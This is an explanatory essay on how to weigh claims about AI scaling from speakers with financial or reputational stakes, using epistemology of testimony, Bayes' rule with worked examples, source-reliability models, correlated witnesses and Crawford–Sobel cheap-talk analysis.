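# Weighing testimony from interested parties about technological progress

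## Who speaks about AI scaling, and what each has to gain

Philosophers use the word "testimony" broadly, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* applies it to anything one person tells another, in court or out of it. Most people learn about a new technology this way, and much of what they hear comes from interested parties, speakers who gain or lose money, standing, work or influence depending on whether listeners believe a claim. Weighing such testimony means deciding how far it should change a listener's credence, the probability the listener gives to the claim.

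Most people who see the newest AI systems before release work for the companies that will sell them. Many prominent doubters also have something to lose if they are wrong, because they have built careers, newsletters or competing research programmes on the expectation that the current approach will stop producing progress. Ignoring everyone with a stake would discard nearly all the first-hand knowledge, but trusting everyone does not work either, because they contradict one another.

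### Four meanings of "scaling continues"

AI scaling means improving AI systems by using more computing power, more data and larger models. The extra computing power can go into training, when software adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit a very large set of examples, or into use, when the finished model runs longer on each problem. A wall claim is a claim that scaling has stopped yielding large gains or soon will stop. "Scaling continues" can mean at least four things, but speakers often argue about wall claims as if a single fact would settle them.

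The claim that AI scaling still works can mean that training error still falls as computing power grows. Training error measures how badly a language model predicts the next fragment of text during training. Researchers commonly describe the relation with a power law, under which each tenfold increase in computing power removes about the same fraction of the remaining avoidable error. That fraction may be small. If it were one tenth, six tenfold increases, a millionfold in all, would leave 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, of the avoidable error. Even if the law held perfectly throughout, nobody could infer from it which tasks the model had learned to do.

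The speaker may also mean that measured capabilities are still rising. One common measure is an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports figures from METR, a research organisation that runs such tests, showing that on certain software tasks the horizon at 50 per cent success has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. These gains do not necessarily come from larger training runs. Williams also cites a METR assessment that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has improved its models' benchmark results at nearly twice the earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because AI now helps with the work. Someone can also report a fast trend without expecting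 it to last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, welcomed the faster estimates but predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

Economic usefulness is a separate matter, and it differs from profit. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites data from the research firm Morningstar indicating that AI text-processing prices have fallen 97 per cent since the end of 2024. That drop benefits buyers but may not benefit sellers. Anthropic's growth slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 45 per cent in the third. A pessimist can emphasize the sharp slowdown, while an optimist can emphasize that the company still grew by nearly half in three months.

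The most ambitious claim about AI scaling is that human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, will arrive by a given date. A great deal of money may depend on this claim. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* quotes David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who wrote that only AGI could justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. The technology analyst Benedict Evans replied, in effect, that generative AI can be a very large business without AGI.

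A laboratory's head of research might announce that scaling has not slowed, because a model trained with ten times the computing power matched the predicted error curve exactly. A columnist might answer that scaling has failed, because the same model cannot run an accounts department unsupervised, which the laboratory had promised it would do by now. Both can be right, because they are judging the model against different predictions. Williams sees much the same pattern in the wider debate, where the strongest sceptical arguments he knows are about the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

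### What the speakers stand to gain or lose

The sums are easiest to see at Anthropic, which filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company's expected valuation is more than $1 trillion and depends on the technology's continued spread. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The larger figure probably includes contracts that Anthropic can still cancel or has only planned, which would nearly double the smaller one.

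Many of these costs are fixed, while revenue rises and falls with use. Slower growth than expected could therefore strain the company's cash, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports from the filing. More than 80 per cent of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, so the business also needs to keep releasing better ones. Mowshowitz reads the core plan as having AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. The firm's ability to pay its bills therefore depends on the future capabilities its executives talk about.

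The suppliers also depend financially on the same beliefs. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, another AI company, by some point in 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Amazon and Google each own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its products. The chipmaker Nvidia pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and OpenAI agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's forecasts of chip demand therefore include purchases by a customer it has promised to finance.

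Critics and researchers publish no prospectus, and a listener has to infer their stakes from what their work depends on.

| Speaker | Money | Employment | Reputation | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives of AI companies | Share value; capital to meet computing contracts | Their own posts; ability to recruit | Earlier promises of fast progress | Permits and power for data centres; talk of danger may bring regulation |
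| Investors | Resale price of holdings; those who stayed out or bet against the sector gain from doubt | Management fees and the next fund | Standing as judges of technology | Tax, competition and securities rules |
| Chip suppliers | Orders; value of shares in their own customers | Jobs that depend on continued expansion | Standing as the indispensable supplier | Export controls and subsidies |
| Employed researchers | Salary and shares | Demand for their speciality; risk in contradicting an employer | Standing of methods they helped to develop | Public research money and access to computing power |
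| Founders of rival approaches | Investment, which comes more easily if current methods look exhausted | Ability to attract staff from larger laboratories | Vindication of a long-held view | Grants for alternative research |
| Professional critics | Subscriptions, books and speaking fees | Columns and posts that depend on a known position | A record of doubt that a breakthrough would spoil | Influence with officials wary of hype |
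| Safety advocates | Donations and grants, which urgency attracts | Posts at institutes and laboratories | Standing as early warners; embarrassment if dangers fail to appear | Rules for powerful models, easier to win if progress looks fast |

A speaker can have conflicting interests. An executive who predicts enormous capabilities attracts capital but also alarms regulators. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a risk factor. Smaller stakes also matter, such as those of Williams, a self-described sceptic who asks his readers for paid subscriptions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models lead to truly advanced AI and advocates "world models" that learn from physical data. Investors who come to share his doubt may back that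 alternative.

Backus and Little (2020), in *I Don't Know*, model experts who care about their reputation for competence and may therefore be reluctant to admit what they do not know. If AI commentators resemble them, listeners will hear many confident predictions, both that scaling will bring rapid progress and that it will stall, and too few admissions of uncertainty.

People are also moved by more than money. In *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*, Guerrero (2021) distinguishes narrow interests, in the wealth and health of oneself and one's family and friends, from broad interests, in what a person thinks is better for others. A safety advocate on a modest salary may have a weak narrow interest and a very strong broad one. Guerrero's worry covers both, since either can affect which evidence a person notices and how candidly they report it. He adds that sometimes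 an interest leads a person to acquire expertise, and sometimes expertise creates the interest. For example, an engineer who concluded early that larger models would keep improving had an obvious reason to join a company building them. Her shares in the company don't explain why she first held that belief, but owning them may make it harder to give up.

### How a novice can choose between experts

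Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a listener needs any evidence that a speaker is reliable. David Hume thought so, because our trust in reports comes from having seen reports match the facts. Thomas Reid answered that children are right to trust others before they have any such experience. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that a default right to believe people doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, because nobody can have good reason, all things considered, to believe both.

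Goldman asks how a novice can justifiably trust one putative expert more than another while remaining a novice, meaning someone who has no opinion on the subject or too little confidence in their opinion to judge the experts by it. He lists five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* presents a very similar list to policy makers as questions.

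Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, who often cannot check the premises, but the novice can still watch how the experts answer each other. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, Goldman treats that as an inconclusive sign that the first has greater expertise, and he warns that quickness and polish may come from coaching. When the evidence in a dispute about AI is a result from an unreleased model, the opposing expert cannot examine it either, so that expert's silence means little.

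Agreement is easy to overcount. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their number adds no evidence, even if the guru is usually right. More generally, Goldman holds that a second believer adds evidence only if that person is more likely to share the first one's view when it is true than when it is false. Ten analysts who repeat one company's briefing fail this test, and so do ten columnists who repeat one disappointed engineer. Credentials do little to separate the sides on scaling. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio are both informally called a "godfather" of AI, and Bengio considers a stall possible but unlikely.

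Goldman argues that a novice who has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none in the rival and nothing else to go on may put more trust in the rival. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. Bias need not explain all of the difference, since companies may have picked more promising drugs to test. Goldman's rule often can't be applied to disputes over AI because both experts have interests, as he says frequently happens. He also thinks a bias shared by a whole field does more damage than bias from one person's fee, because an outsider can hardly detect it and the colleagues one would ask for a second opinion share it.

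He thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a question that only specialists can answer today may become one that anybody can answer later. His example is a forecast of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, which ordinary people cannot check now but can check on the day by looking at the sky. Similarly, whether an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was a question for specialists in 2022, but after July 2025 anyone could look up the result and see that one had.

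Some philosophers think this programme promises too much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that novices have little chance of settling the issue themselves, and doubts that judging the experts' reliability will dependably help them. Guerrero raises a different problem in an earlier essay, *Living with Ignorance*, where he asks what follows if every available expert may be biased, which he suspects is usually the case. His later paper describes the worst case as one where everyone with the relevant expertise has an interest in the same conclusion. Knowledge of unreleased AI models comes close to this. The situation is better for public evidence, because the critics and rival founders can also read it and have reasons to look for faults.

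### Why a stake is not a refutation

Dismissing a claim about AI scaling because the speaker has a financial interest in it is a fallacy that logic textbooks call the circumstantial ad hominem. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* describes it as treating a belief as unproved or mistaken because the believer's circumstances probably bias their judgement. The error is clear when a chip supplier forecasts strong demand, because the supplier profits if people believe the forecast but also has evidence about demand in its order book.

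Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* says the fallacy is persuasive because it resembles a sensible precaution. Judges step aside from cases that touch their own interests, and readers want to know who pays a journalist. But the page adds that arguments are different from decisions. A listener has to rely on a judge's impartiality because nobody can rerun the judgement, while anyone with the skill can check an argument step by step, whoever wrote it.

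The philosopher David Hitchcock denies that there is an ad hominem fallacy. In *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* he grants that an allegation of bias cannot prove a position wrong, but argues that people who make such allegations are seldom trying to prove that. In one of his examples, a speaker giving a 2005 talk on climate change claimed on a slide that people with much to lose from a change of policy backed nearly all criticism of global climate predictions. When Hitchcock asked what the audience should conclude, the speaker answered that the critics were not seeking the truth, and later agreed that he had wanted listeners to scrutinise them with extra care. Hitchcock considers that a legitimate warning. Douglas Walton, whose view Scientific American summarises, holds that such attacks are usually fallacious but can be fair when they bear on the point at issue.

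Hitchcock may be too generous about how listeners respond to the warning. The speaker's first answer went well beyond "check this carefully". Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even when the audience recognises that it is irrelevant. So a remark about somebody's shares can make listeners take an argument less seriously even when the shares have no bearing on it.

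How much a speaker's stake matters depends on how much of the claim rests on the speaker's word. If an executive publishes a test with its questions and the model's answers, other people can rerun it. The executive's shares don't affect whether the arithmetic is right, though they may help explain why the company published that test and not another. If the same executive says only that the next model, which nobody outside the company has seen, is a great leap, the listener has only the executive's word, and the stake is a good reason to give it less weight. The same holds for a critic who reports that unnamed insiders have privately given up on scaling. Discounting either speaker's word, even entirely, leaves the listener with the other evidence and doesn't support the opposite claim.

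## How much a claim should move a listener when the speaker has a stake

The advice to give an interested speaker's word "less weight" is vague. Probability theory can make it exact if the listener estimates how likely the speaker would be to make the statement if it were true, and how likely if it were false.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A credence of 60 per cent means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence when new evidence arrives, then becomes a single multiplication:

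odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(statement | claim true) ÷ P(statement | claim false)

The vertical bar means "given that". A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the listener's belief unchanged. A ratio of 3 triples the odds, which raises a probability of 60 per cent to about 82 per cent.

A stake mainly raises the chance that a speaker would affirm a claim if it were false. It has less effect on the chance that they would affirm a true one, because people usually affirm true claims that suit them whether or not money is involved. Suppose a disinterested engineer and an executive with a stake would each affirm a true claim with probability 0.95, but the engineer would affirm a false one with probability 0.05 and the executive with probability 0.70. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, is 19 for the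 engineer and about 1.36 for the executive. A listener who starts at 60 per cent should therefore move to 97 per cent on the engineer's word, but only to 67 per cent on the executive's. That 67 per cent is the incentive-adjusted credence, the credence left after allowing for how readily the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false.

How much a listener should discount a claim depends on how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false, not on the size of the stake or the speaker's sincerity. An executive with a billion dollars at risk may make fewer false claims than a columnist with a small newsletter if outsiders can check the executive's claims next month and nobody will ever check the columnist's. Someone with a motivated belief, meaning a sincere belief shaped by what is profitable or pleasant to think, would keep affirming it if it were false, so the listener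 should discount their word as much as a liar's.

### An executive and a critic

A listener might give a 60 per cent probability to the claim that "scaling continues", in one sense of the phrase: measured capabilities will rise as fast next year as they did this year. An executive of an AI company may affirm the claim, stay silent or admit that progress is slowing. A well-known critic may say that progress has stalled or concede that it continues. All the probabilities for what the executive and the critic would say are invented.

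| Statement | Probability if scaling continues | Probability if it is slowing | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive says scaling continues | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 67% |
| Executive stays silent | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 23% |
| Executive admits slowing | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 17% |
| Critic announces a wall | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 55% |
| Critic concedes progress | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 94% |

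Each row starts again from 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5. In the top row, multiplying those odds by 0.95/0.70 gives about 2.04, and 2.04 divided by 3.04 is 67 per cent.

The executive's admission and the critic's concession are statements against interest, meaning that they harm the speaker's interests if believed. The executive seldom admits that scaling has slowed, even when it has, but he is more than seven times as likely to admit it then as when scaling continues, so his admission is strong evidence. His reassurance is weak evidence because he usually gives it whether or not scaling continues. With these numbers, he affirms scaling 85 per cent of the time. The frequent small rises and rare large falls in the listener's confidence cancel out, leaving the average at exactly the 60 per cent he began with, so a listener who expects such interviews to raise his confidence on average has made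 a mistake.

Changing the inputs changes these answers, in some cases by a lot. If the probability that the executive would wrongly affirm scaling is 0.30, his statement leaves the listener 83 per cent confident; at 0.50 the figure is 74 per cent, and at 0.90 it is only 61. The result for the critic's concession is more sensitive, because it depends on the very small probability of a mistaken concession. Raising that probability from 0.02 to 0.05 cuts the listener's confidence from 94 to 86 per cent, and raising it to 0.10 cuts it to 75. The same changes barely affect the result when the critic announces a wall, which becomes 56 or 57 per cent instead of 55. Nobody knows whether a given critic would concede wrongly one time in fifty or one time in ten, so a listener can rely on a concession being strong evidence for scaling, but not on the exact figure of 94 per cent.

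If lawyers have told every executive to say nothing before a share sale, silence is equally likely whether the news is good or bad, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it shouldn't change a listener's view. In general, whether silence should count against a speaker depends on how speakers expect listeners to interpret it.

A listener also has to check that a statement really goes against the speaker's interest. An executive who says that larger training runs are giving poor returns may be about to launch a product built on a different method. A critic may concede a small point to look fair before pressing a large one. Either of them could gain from making the statement even if it were false, which makes them more likely to do so and removes most of the statement's force as evidence.

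### Deriving the numbers from the speaker's motives

The executive's 0.70 was a guess. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) shows how to derive such numbers from what a speaker wants. Psychologists use "vigilance" to mean guarding against being misled. In the paper's model, a speaker chooses words for their effect on what the listener does, and the listener, knowing this, reasons backwards from the words.

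Let *a* be an action open to the listener, such as buying shares. Write L(a) for what it is worth to the listener and S(a) for what the speaker gets out of it. The speaker values the action at

J(a) = λL(a) + (1 − λ)S(a)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the speaker puts on the listener's good. A speaker with λ = 1 is purely altruistic, and one with λ = 0 cares only about their own reward.

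The speaker next considers how a listener who took each possible utterance *u* at face value would act. If π(a | u) is the probability that such a listener takes action *a*, the speaker chooses words according to

P(u | L, S, λ) ∝ exp[β Σ J(a) π(a | u)]

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the sum runs over the available actions. The number β measures how consistently the speaker picks the words that serve them best. When β is zero, the speaker picks words at random.

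The wary listener then applies Bayes' rule to everything they are unsure about at once:

P(L, S, λ | u) ∝ P(u | L, S, λ) P(L) P(S) P(λ)

One statement can therefore change the listener's beliefs about three things: how good the action is, what the speaker gains from it (S) and how much the speaker cares (λ). Summing over the possible values of S and λ gives the listener's credence about how good the action is.

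A small case shows how the equations work. Buying shares is worth +1 to the listener if scaling continues and −1 if it is slowing, and not buying is worth nothing to anyone. The speaker can praise the shares or warn against them, and expects the listener to obey. Let λ be one half, let β be 3, and let the listener know both, as well as the speaker's reward. The chance of praise is then 1/(1 + e^(−3J)), where J is the speaker's value for a purchase. For a listener who starts at 50 per cent, the results are:

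| Speaker's reward if the listener buys | Chance of praise if shares are good | Chance of praise if shares are bad | Credence that shares are good, after praise | Credence that shares are bad, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 82% | 82% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 55% | 94% |

As the speaker's reward grows, praise loses nearly all its value as evidence, while a warning gains some. The same incentive is therefore a reason to discount a convenient claim and to give extra weight to one against the speaker's interest. Oktar and colleagues did not simulate warnings, but their equations imply this result.

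Researchers simulated a listener who must choose among three actions and hears a speaker recommend one of them. If the listener thinks the speaker is purely selfish, the recommendation changes nothing. If the listener thinks the speaker is purely altruistic, the speaker's reward makes no difference. If the listener thinks the speaker is somewhere in between, a larger reward for the speaker makes the listener believe the recommendation less, even though the simulation draws the two parties' rewards independently. Statisticians call this explaining away. Water on a window suggests rain, but less so once you notice that the sprinkler is on, even if nobody turned it on because of the weather. Similarly, a speaker's bonus is another possible explanation for a recommendation, which makes the recommendation weaker evidence of quality. In an online experiment, people's judgements of credit-card recommendations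 broadly followed the model.

A speaker's stake need not lower trust. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) adds a parameter, ρ, for how closely the speaker's and listener's rewards are related. If each reward is either 0 or 1, and the speaker is known to gain, the chance that the listener gains too is (1 − ρ)/2 + ρ. Before the speaker has said anything, that chance is 50 per cent if the rewards are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 75 per cent if ρ = 0.5.

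People arguing about AI often conflate a stake in a claim being true with a stake in its being believed. An employee who cannot sell her shares for ten years gains mainly if scaling continues, while one who can sell next week gains if buyers believe it will. The first employee's optimism deserves more trust, but even she gains when investors believe scaling will continue, because an AI company needs outside capital to survive.

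The simulated speakers are free to say false things, but an interested party can often mislead without doing so. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues) gives the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper about vigilance in AI systems, cites research suggesting that listeners are poorly guarded against speakers who exploit the inferences they expect listeners to draw.

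A listener can use Bayes' rule to weigh a selectively reported truth by asking how likely the speaker was to find something of this kind to report. Suppose a company tries a new model on 20 benchmarks, and each has a one in ten chance of showing a jump by luck. The chance of at least one jump is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. A truthful announcement of one jump therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.14, which would raise a listener's confidence that the model is better from 60 to about 63 per cent.

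### Learning about the claim and the speaker together

Listeners often don't know how reliable a speaker is, but they can judge partly from what the speaker says. Someone who announces that the earth is flat, for example, should lose credibility. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares philosophers' two best-known mathematical models of this inference, one by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann and the other by Erik Olsson.

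Bovens and Hartmann suppose that a speaker is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose statements have no connection with the facts. Let *h* be the listener's credence in the claim, *r* the credence that the speaker is reliable, and *a* the probability that a randomiser affirms the claim. When the speaker affirms it, the listener revises both credences:

new credence in the claim = h[r + (1 − r)a] ÷ [hr + (1 − r)a]

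new credence that the speaker is reliable = hr ÷ [hr + (1 − r)a]

The parameter *a* represents the speaker's bias. Merdes and colleagues set it at 0.5, as Bovens and Hartmann do by default, which suits a stranger with no known leaning. A company spokesman reading from a script would have a value near 1.

The executive in the worked example fits this model if the listener gives him a 25 per cent chance of being reliable and sets *a* at 0.93. A reliable executive affirms that scaling continues only when it does, while a scripted one affirms it 93 per cent of the time either way. Combining the two gives the 0.95 and 0.70 in the table. When the executive says that scaling continues, the listener's credence in the claim rises from 60 to 67 per cent, as before. But the listener's trust in him falls from 25 to 18 per cent, because a scripted executive was more likely than a reliable one to say so.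 If he instead stays silent or admits that scaling is not continuing, trust rises to 67 per cent.

Under the formula, affirming a claim raises a speaker's credibility only if the listener's credence in the claim was already higher than *a*. A stranger with an *a* of 0.5 therefore gains credibility by affirming any claim the listener already thought more likely than not, while the executive gains it only if the listener was already more than 93 per cent sure.

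Olsson lets reliability take any value *x* from 0 to 1, where *x* is the probability that the speaker tells the truth. The listener spreads their credence over those values in a distribution τ(x) with mean M. After the speaker affirms the claim,

new credence in the claim = Mh ÷ [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)]

new τ(x) = τ(x) × [xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)] ÷ [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)]

Suppose a listener's distribution over the speaker's reliability is τ(x) = 2x, so that its mean M is two-thirds, and the speaker makes a claim to which the listener gave only 20 per cent. The listener's credence in the claim rises to 33 per cent because they think the speaker fairly reliable, but their estimate of that reliability falls from 67 to 58 per cent because they had thought the claim unlikely.

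Unlike Bovens and Hartmann's version, Olsson's allows for speakers who are worse than random, with M below one half, whose statements count as evidence for the opposite. But Olsson's single number *x* is the same whether the claim is true or false, so it describes incompetence or habitual lying better than it describes the effect of a stake. The executive tells the truth 95 per cent of the time when scaling continues and at most 30 per cent of the time when it is slowing, so no single value of *x* fits both cases.

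Both models assume that a speaker's reliability doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Merdes and colleagues think this assumption is sound for most claims but allow exceptions, and AI scaling may well be one. If progress is slowing, the company is under more financial pressure and its executives have more reason to shade the truth. If the executive has a 25 per cent chance of being reliable when scaling continues but only 10 per cent when it is slowing, his reassurance leaves the listener 63 per cent confident that scaling continues, instead of 67.

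### Reversing a claim, and discounting it twice

Under Bayes' rule, even complete distrust of a speaker is seldom a reason to believe the opposite of what he says. If an executive would say that scaling is continuing whether or not it is, his statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a listener who was 60 per cent confident that it is continuing should stay at 60 per cent. The listener should go below 60 only if the executive is more likely to make the statement when scaling is slowing than when it is continuing. For example, a bank that has never discussed its solvency may worry its depositors by suddenly announcing that it is solvent, because healthy banks don't usually make such announcements. But an executive's shareholding alone is not a reason to think that his statement is like the bank's.

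Ordinary people do seem to reverse, finding a claim less convincing once an unreliable source makes it. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 99 people to rate how convincing claims were, first on their own and then as coming from a named source. For example, the claim that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough came from either a nurse or a drug addict. On a scale from 0 to 10, reliable sources raised ratings by an average of 1.84 points, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. Collins and colleagues take the drop as support for reversal. But ratings may have dropped because a claim printed in a questionnaire without a source can seem to have the researchers' support, and naming a drug addict as the source removes it.

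The opposite error is to apply the same discount more than once. A listener who has set the executive's false-affirmation rate at 0.70 because of his shares has already accounted for them. Lowering the resulting 67 per cent towards 60 "because he would say that" counts the shares twice. This mistake is easy to make with track records. If the 0.70 came from the executive's past announcements, it already reflects his stake, because he had one when he made them.

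In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a listener might discount twice by leaving the chance that an unreliable executive would affirm scaling anyway at 93 per cent and also halving the chance that he is reliable, from 25 to 12.5 per cent. If he affirms scaling, the listener's confidence in it ends up at 63 per cent, which is only slightly too low. The error is larger if he declines to affirm it, which is more informative. The listener's confidence should then fall to 20 per cent but falls only to 32.

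### How distrust can drive listeners apart

A listener who updates trust and belief together loses trust in people whose claims they doubt, and then learns less from those people's next claim. Two listeners might both start out 50 per cent confident in scaling. One thinks executives tell the truth 70 per cent of the time and critics 50 per cent, and the other thinks the reverse. Both hear an executive affirm scaling and a critic say it has hit a wall. By Olsson's formula, the first listener ends at 70 per cent and the second at 30. If each rates the side they distrust at 40 per cent, slightly worse than chance, they end at 78 and 22.

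Oktar and colleagues suggest that something like this helps explain political polarisation, because partisans assume that the other side's sources are selfish. Collins and colleagues point out that simulated societies built on Olsson's model typically split into opposed camps.

One reply is that the two listeners updated correctly, and any error was in the trust they started with. Track records, where they exist, can correct that trust because they don't depend on whether the listener agrees with the speaker.

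McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, questions how often an improbable statement should damage a witness's credibility. If someone reports which ticket won a fair lottery, the report was very improbable beforehand, but only because it was specific. A liar could have named any of a million other tickets, so a lie was also unlikely to name that one. By the same reasoning, an insider's benchmark score isn't suspicious merely for being exact. The listener should ask whether the score is higher than the insider could honestly expect.

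She also argues that agreement between independent witnesses can restore credibility that one of them lost. Bovens and Hartmann's equations show how. Suppose a listener gives a surprising claim a 10 per cent chance of being true and each witness a 30 per cent chance of being reliable, with *a* at 0.5. After one witness affirms the claim, trust in that witness falls to 8 per cent. As a second, third, fourth and fifth witness independently affirm it, that trust rises to 13, 19, 26 and 33 per cent, slightly above where it began, and credence in the claim reaches 71 per cent. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested this model on people who heard from several sources, some independent and some with a shared background, and report support for it.

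### Counting witnesses who share their errors

The recovery depends on the witnesses being independent, and people who comment on AI often aren't. Colleagues see the same internal results, hold the same shares and eat lunch together. Critics read one another. Statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent witnesses such a group is worth:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

Here *n* is the number of witnesses and *r* is now the correlation between their errors, not reliability. The formula comes from averaging their estimates. Independent errors partly cancel, so the average of *n* equally noisy estimates has 1/n the variance of one estimate. Correlated errors cancel less, so the variance is [1 + (n − 1)r]/n times that of one estimate. The effective number is how many independent estimates would give an average with the same variance.

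Five colleagues whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent witnesses. Even a whole company of them would count as fewer than two, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, and here that is about 1.7. When the correlation is 1, as with Goldman's guru and his followers, any number of witnesses counts as one.

If five executives like the one in the example all say that scaling continues, a listener who treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 1.36 five times and goes from 60 to 87 per cent. Counting the five as 1.5 independent speakers gives about 70 per cent. This is an approximation, because the formula is meant for numerical estimates with equal variances and equal correlations, but it is far more accurate than treating all five as independent.

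A listener should discount agreement among speakers only if their errors are correlated, and errors are harder to observe than statements. Five honest engineers who measured the same thing separately will agree because they are all right, and a listener who took their agreement as a sign of collusion would discard excellent evidence. The best guide is the speakers' past mistakes. If five analysts missed the same turning point in the same direction, their errors are probably correlated. Agreement between a critic and an executive is stronger evidence than agreement between two executives, because the critic's and executive's stakes would probably bias them in opposite directions.

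### When the evidence does not settle whom to trust

All these methods need an estimate of how a speaker behaves, and a listener can often defend more than one estimate. The executive belongs to the class of chief executives who are raising money, who might affirm scaling with probability 0.90 even when they were wrong. He also belongs to a class of one, and his own record of technical forecasts might put the figure at 0.30. After hearing his reassurance, the listener should be 61 per cent confident in scaling on the first estimate and 83 per cent on the second. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and more facts about the executive don't always solve it, because each new fact puts him in another class.

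Averaging the two readings is better than suspending judgement, which ignores the fact that credence should rise on both. With equal weight on the two classes, the false-affirmation rate is 0.60 and the resulting credence is 70 per cent. Critics of averaging object that nothing in the evidence fixed the weights as equal, so choosing the weights raises the same problem as choosing between the classes.

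They are right about that, but a listener rarely needs one exact figure and can use the whole range, 61 to 83 per cent, to make the decision. A pension fund that would invest at any credence above 55 per cent can go ahead without choosing between the classes. One that requires 75 per cent can't, and would do better to check how the executive's earlier forecasts turned out than to ask him again.

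## When words alone inform, and when costs are needed

The executive in the earlier examples affirms a false claim 70 per cent of the time, however his listeners respond, but real speakers adjust. If investors begin to discount talk of rapid progress, an executive may exaggerate more, and investors who expect that will discount his claims further. Game theorists handle this by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of habits, one for the speaker and one for the listener, in which neither would gain by changing their own habit if the other kept theirs.

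### Cheap talk between people who partly agree

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. A conference remark that progress is "very fast" usually qualifies. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much such remarks can convey when the speaker and the listener want similar but not identical things (*Strategic Information Transmission*, 1982).

In the standard example, a number θ between 0 and 1 describes the state of the world, say how fast AI will improve next year. The executive knows θ, and the listener considers every value equally likely. After hearing him she chooses a number *a*, such as the share of her fund to put into AI companies. She would like *a* to equal θ. He would like it to be a little higher, at θ + b, where b is his bias. Each of them loses the square of the gap between *a* and their own ideal:

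listener's loss = (a − θ)²

executive's loss = (a − θ − b)²

Let b be 0.05. The executive can't announce θ exactly, because if she believed exact announcements, he would add 0.05 to each. But he can truthfully say which of several intervals θ lies in, and she then chooses the midpoint, her best guess. For this to be an equilibrium, an executive whose θ falls exactly on a border must be indifferent between the claims on either side. Otherwise, executives near the border would switch to the claim they preferred.

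Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, turns that condition into an equation. Call three neighbouring borders x, y and z. An executive at y would like the listener to choose y + b, and he is indifferent only if y + b lies halfway between the two midpoints she might choose:

y + b = ½[(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

So each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2 here. If there are three intervals and the lowest has length L, then L + (L + 0.2) + (L + 0.4) = 1, so L is about 0.133 and the borders fall at about 0.133 and 0.467. Four intervals would require 4L + 1.2 = 1, which would make L negative, so at most three messages can work.

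The executive might call them "slow", "moderate" and "fast", and the listener would respond with 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. An executive at the upper border, 0.467, would like her to choose 0.517. That is 0.217 from both 0.3 and 0.733, so he is indifferent between saying "moderate" and "fast".

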